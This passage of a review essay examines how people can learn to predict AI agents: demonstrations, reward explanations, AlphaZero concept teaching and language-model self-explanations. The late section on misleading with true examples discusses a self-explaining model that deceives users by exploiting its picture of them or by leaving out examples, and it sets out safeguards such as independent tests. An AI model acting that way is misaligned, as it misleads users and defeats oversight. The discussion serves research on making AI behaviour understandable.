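*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had already found the same weakness in a similar game with 164 pairs. The table shows the learners' average scores. People who played without a teacher scored 59, and people who could see the value of every object scored 168.

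| Teacher's view | Messages | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the same features as the learner | 100 | 98 |
| Sees only the values | 59 | 105 |

Without a shared view, learners who received messages did no better than learners with no teacher. Messages could fail in the same way with a robot that classifies the ground by how far its wheels sink. A sentence about "mud" would mislead a worker who uses the word for anything brown and wet, while a demonstration would show the robot driving across a patch that looks muddy but is firm.

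Both comparisons may underrate demonstrations chosen by a teaching algorithm. In the second experiment of 2023, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers were playing well instead of choosing informative examples. Cakmak and Lopes found that people rarely pick the best demonstrations without advice. In the more complex condition, teachers found it easy to give demonstrations but learners found them hard to learn from, which suggests that most of the effort fell on the learners. A program that selects its examples could reduce that effort.

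### What each form is good for

None of these studies compares carefully chosen demonstrations with a plain statement of the reward for the same agent, so the choice has to be based on what each form still requires the person to do.

| Form | Conveys well | Leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Exact trade-offs for every situation | Finding the possible routes and comparing them |
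| A rule or summary in words | Which features matter and how they combine | Matching the words to what the agent detects, and extending the rule to new cases |
| A demonstration | What the agent does in a real situation | Working out why |
| A demonstration with a rejected alternative | Why the agent gave up one option for another | Applying the trade-off elsewhere |

An engineer who certifies the delivery robot could start with the reward weights and a planning program. A worker on a building site would probably do better with one sentence and a few demonstrations. The worker could first see a patch of mud marked on the screen, to learn what the robot counts as mud, and read that crossing it is as bad for the robot as three extra steps. The worker could then watch the robot take the two-step detour in one demonstration and drive through the mud in another, each with the rejected route drawn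 beside it, and predict what the robot will do at three patches in a row.

Sumers and colleagues suggest that teachers may narrate a demonstration to establish the words that later explanations need. *From Actions to Words* proposes attaching a clip to every pattern in a text summary, which would also give readers a chance to notice errors in the text. However, a clip could not confirm a claim about how often an agent does something, because an agent that checks for walls in one clip may still do so rarely.

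A teaching algorithm could in principle choose which form to use. The sentence "mud is at least as bad as two steps" gives the same bound as demonstrating the two-step detour, so Set Cover Optimal Teaching would treat one of them as redundant. But a person might understand only one, or need both. The algorithm would therefore have to estimate how likely the person is to understand each form, which Qian and colleagues' program does only for demonstrations.

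## What if the agent has no short reward function to teach?

Three weights describe the delivery robot's whole objective, but few agents have such a simple one. In others, a neural network computes the reward using millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. A program that books travel or writes software may have no reward function for the task its user sets. Some teaching methods fail in these cases, but others don't need a reward function.

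### What the methods take for granted

Set Cover Optimal Teaching and the scaffolded lessons based on it assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few named features. If a neural network computes the reward from a camera image instead, a program can still compute which of two routes scores higher. But the comparison no longer gives a bound such as "mud is at least as bad as two actions", because the reward has no separate weight for mud.

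These methods also assume that the learner knows everything about the task except the weights. Suppose there is a kerb behind a patch of mud, and the robot cannot climb kerbs. The robot goes round both, which adds six actions. A worker who doesn't know the robot can't climb kerbs will conclude that mud is at least as bad as six actions, which is twice the true penalty.

Set Cover Optimal Teaching also assumes that the agent acts optimally. A badly trained robot might take four extra actions to avoid one patch of mud, then drive through another that it could have avoided with two. The first choice implies a penalty of at least four and the second a penalty of at most two, so no reward function fits both. The method would not encounter this contradiction, because it computes the best behaviour from the reward function and demonstrates that, so the lesson would show better behaviour than the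 robot's own.

The algorithms need a small world that a computer can simulate, because Set Cover Optimal Teaching cannot go through every starting state in city traffic. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

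Other methods need less information about the agent. Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box and explains the agent from its observed behaviour or from a simpler model that imitates it.

| Method | Needs from the agent | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set Cover Optimal Teaching | Weights on named features | Every state of the task |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Action values | A simulator |
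| Critical states, by entropy | Action probabilities | A collection of states |
| Summaries for imitation learners | Its action in each state | A measure of similarity between states |
| AI Teacher and PPS | Its policy | A list of policies the learner might believe in |
| Clips from unusual places | Its policy | A way to move the agent there |
| SySLLM's text summaries | A record of what it saw, did and received | Rules that turn each step into text |

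Methods that use only the policy can describe an agent that makes mistakes or pursues no consistent objective. But they give the learner no trade-off to apply in a new environment, so the learner can only extend the agent's behaviour to similar states. AI Teacher also depends indirectly on a reward function, because its designers produced the list of possible beliefs by shuffling the robot's weights.

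### Contrasts for a learned reward function

Designers often cannot write down what they want from an agent, so they have a program learn a reward function from people's demonstrations or preferences. This function is usually a neural network and may reward the wrong behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes explaining it with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state. One is part of what the agent did, the other is an alternative, and each is shown with its average reward. If a car scores 4 for driving straight on and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer might guess that the function penalises swerving.

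Lee and colleagues used counterfactual routes that the learner was likely to expect, but Wehner and colleagues have no model of what the viewer believes. Their program instead scores each contrast on six criteria, scales each score to between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted sum. They tried 30 sets of weights and kept the one whose contrasts taught a simulated learner best.

| Criterion | What the program favours | Weight in the best set |
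|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Two trajectories that resemble each other | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | A contrast unlike those already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | A start where the policy strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | An alternative that earns a high reward | 0.30 |

The program uses the policy's entropy to measure state importance, because the method does not produce action values. The text describes the score as negative entropy, which is highest where the policy's choice of action is least random. But the printed formula is entropy itself, which would favour the states where the choice is most random.

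The researchers compared three ways to generate the alternatives. A tree search starts from each state of the original trajectory, tries many continuations, and returns the contrast with the highest score. Deviate and Continue, which needs less computation, makes three choices that differ from the original, then follows the agent's policy, and also returns the highest-scoring contrast. The baseline picks a starting point and actions at random.

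The test used a simulated burning building, where an agent had 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. A program learned its own version of this reward from 1,000 expert trajectories, and the contrasts had to explain that version.

| | Tree search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
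| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds to generate one contrast | 14.9 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average starting step | 21 | 20 | 43 |

The learner was a small neural network that studied 800 contrasts and then predicted the rewards of trajectories it had not seen. It learned most from the tree search's contrasts and far less from random ones, but even its best predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, which accounts for about a third of their variation. The method generates contrasts without named features, but in this test of whether anyone can learn from them, the network received each trajectory as 46 hand-made features, such as the average distance to the nearest person.

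Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people would learn anything, and recommend a user study. Few people would study 800 contrasts, and they may not value the same qualities as the network. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 people chose between counterfactual explanations of a program's predictions. Their preferences matched the proximity criterion in only 64% of cases. This is a reason to doubt that similarity deserves almost the largest weight, although the pilot did not test trajectories.

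Later work examines the reward models that developers use to score answers when training language models. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method that rewrites one of two answers and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. Many such comparisons indicate what the model rewards.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a separate language model to explain a reward model's scores in words. One statement might be that answers with a concrete example score higher. A program tests this by adding an example to the lower-scoring answer and removing the example from the other. The statement passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls, and further training makes the explainer produce more statements that pass. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's statements passed both checks,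 compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the earlier contrastive method. This is clear progress, but more than half still failed at least one check. The checks measure fidelity to the reward model, so they don't show whether a reader could predict its next score.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, has a short objective: to win or at least draw. Every chess player already knows this objective, but it barely helps them predict AlphaZero's moves, because the difficulty is all in the planning. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for what they call concepts, which are more specific than the objective but more general than a single move.

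They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a line that it considered and rejected:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps the concept simple. The inequality has the same form as the bound from a robot's demonstration, but it uses the network's internal activity instead of named features. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

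Most of the patterns found this way are useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues first tested each one on a student program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, and they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The copy trained on the pattern improved much more on its test positions. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 rounds of training by self-play.

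This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, 27.1% failed a novelty test, which checked whether the pattern was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between people. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

The human students were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved about four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles had no labels or explanations.

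| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but if that describes the variation between concepts, it should be at least 0.32, because eight gains and two losses produced a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of learning.

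It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison, as a copy of the student program did. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test and then chose a different one. A player can apparently predict a move without trusting it enough to play it, and the scoring counts this as a failure.

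The researchers chose experts because such players might be just able to grasp the concepts and can pick up a pattern from positions without having words for it. A non-expert lacks both advantages. Someone who has just learned the rules would see four unrelated positions, each with a surprising move. The study shows that people who already know a domain extremely well can learn from examples even when nobody can name what the examples have in common. A method for non-experts has to supply much of that knowledge.

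### When the agent is a language model

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses each step, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Its tasks can now run for many hours. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that most interpretability techniques were developed for static models and fit such agents badly, because an agent's decisions compound over time and depend on context. Knowing what a reward model favours would not help a user much either, since the user would still have to work out which of countless possible steps leads to that outcome.

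People need help predicting these agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes first-time users whose mental models, formed by trial and error, remained incomplete and tied to one task. Some typed only the first step of a job, expecting to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.

The agent may still have a short rule to teach, such as how probable something must be before it acts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief from some of its responses and used it to predict others. More capable models came closer to acting on a fixed threshold, and predicting them took less information about each setting. If an agent recommended a drug whenever it put the probability of infection above 30%, a doctor could learn that number as easily as a worker learns the penalty for mud. But a statistical procedure made the paper's predictions,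 rather than people, and a doctor would also have to estimate the agent's belief about each patient.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model do the teaching itself. A method counts as agentic interpretability if the model helps without waiting for the right question, the explanation develops over several turns of conversation, and the model estimates what the user knows and uses that estimate to improve the user's understanding of the model. For example, the model might remember that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or quiz the user to find out where they are confused.

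This is closed-loop teaching with a conversation in place of the particle filter. It needs no list of features or possible beliefs, so a user can bring up a misunderstanding that no designer foresaw. However, the model's representation of the user may be implicit, and if so, nobody can inspect it as they could a set of probabilities.

Kim and colleagues make a proposal but report no experiment. They suggest testing people on new cases. For example, a user who has learned from a model's explanations that it favors flowery language should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. They expect such tests to be expensive and hard to repeat, because each person's replies change the lesson, and recommend using language models in place of people during development.

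A model may not be able to form an accurate picture of its user. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had people play a six-round game with each of five language-model agents that had different personalities. In every round, players could talk to the agent before they chose to cooperate or defect. When language models predicted these choices, they relied on what players had said they would do. Players behaved differently with different agents, but the predictions barely changed. Access to the conversation made the predictions more accurate when players kept their word and less accurate when they broke it. A teaching model that relied on users' statements in the same way might take "I understand" as proof of understanding and move on.

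### Can people predict a language model from its explanations?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested a simpler case, the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4. Their 28 participants saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a related question. They predicted again after seeing the model's explanation of its first answer.

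Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while people became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Part of the small gain in accuracy may have come from seeing the question a second time.

The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the second question. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail like this.

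Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is uneven because the models could decline to guess. Still, a developer who used language models as stand-ins, as Kim and colleagues recommend, could greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

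A single answer is also much easier to predict than hours of work. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes an experiment that is closer to predicting an agent's behaviour. People watched three trajectories of a scripted agent on a grid, saw the first 20 steps of another trajectory, and predicted the next five. Researchers could run the same test with records of a language-model agent's work. Surveys cannot replace this test. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), researchers asked people about five types of failure that violate a user's expectations, and whether they would delegate similar tasks again. The answers can show how people respond to a surprise, but not whether a lesson would have prevented it.

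### Misleading with true examples

A teacher can mislead people with genuine examples by leaving others out. Suppose a supplier shows a worker only cases where a robot takes a short detour round mud. The worker may come to expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. In the driving study, people who had seen only one of the car's two manoeuvres made this kind of mistake.

Trust in the teacher can make an omission more harmful. A worker who believes that a helpful teacher chose an example with a two-action detour has reason to think that mud is not much worse than two extra actions. If mud is much worse and the teacher is hiding this, the trusting worker's estimate will be less accurate than that of a worker who saw the detour as part of an ordinary delivery.

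Omissions can be unintentional. In the burning building, the optimised contrasts started around step 21 of 75 on average, compared with around step 43 for the random ones. The program selected early starts because rewards varied more there. A viewer would therefore see less of how the learned function treats the stage after the agent has rescued everyone, when the extinguisher is the only remaining source of true reward.

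The risk is greater when the agent explains itself. A model that intends to deceive users can use its understanding of them to deceive them better, and Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit such models. An honest model can also mislead, because models have little insight into why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but cannot explain the rules.

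One safeguard is a separate teacher. Most machine teaching already works this way, since the program that picks the robot's demonstrations has no stake in how the robot appears. A separate teacher can still be wrong, as when SySLLM described a randomly acting agent as predictable. He et al. reduce such errors by testing each statement against the reward model. These tests can catch false statements but not important omissions. For an agent that explains itself, Kim et al. suggest that researchers alter the model's internal workings during the conversation and compare its explanations with what happens. They also recommend ending with a written report that other people can check.

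Another safeguard is to test the learner on situations that someone other than the teacher has drawn at random from the agent's real work. If the lesson leaves out a kind of situation that makes up 10% of that work, a test of 20 random situations has an 88% chance of including at least one example. If it makes up 1%, the chance is 18%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 situations. Rare and dangerous situations therefore need their own tests. Having someone else choose the questions matters because a teacher who also sets the test could make a poor lesson look successful. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers had constructed the second question.

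Learners can also choose the questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting chess players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, so that they can find out why it rejected their plan. A worker who suspects that the supplier's demonstrations are one-sided could ask for one with a patch of mud and a long detour. This works only if the worker thinks of the question and the answer shows what the agent does. AlphaZero replies with an actual move, but a language-model agent may just describe what it would do, which is another self-explanation. To see what it actually does, the user has to run it on that case, which could take many hours per question if the task is that long.
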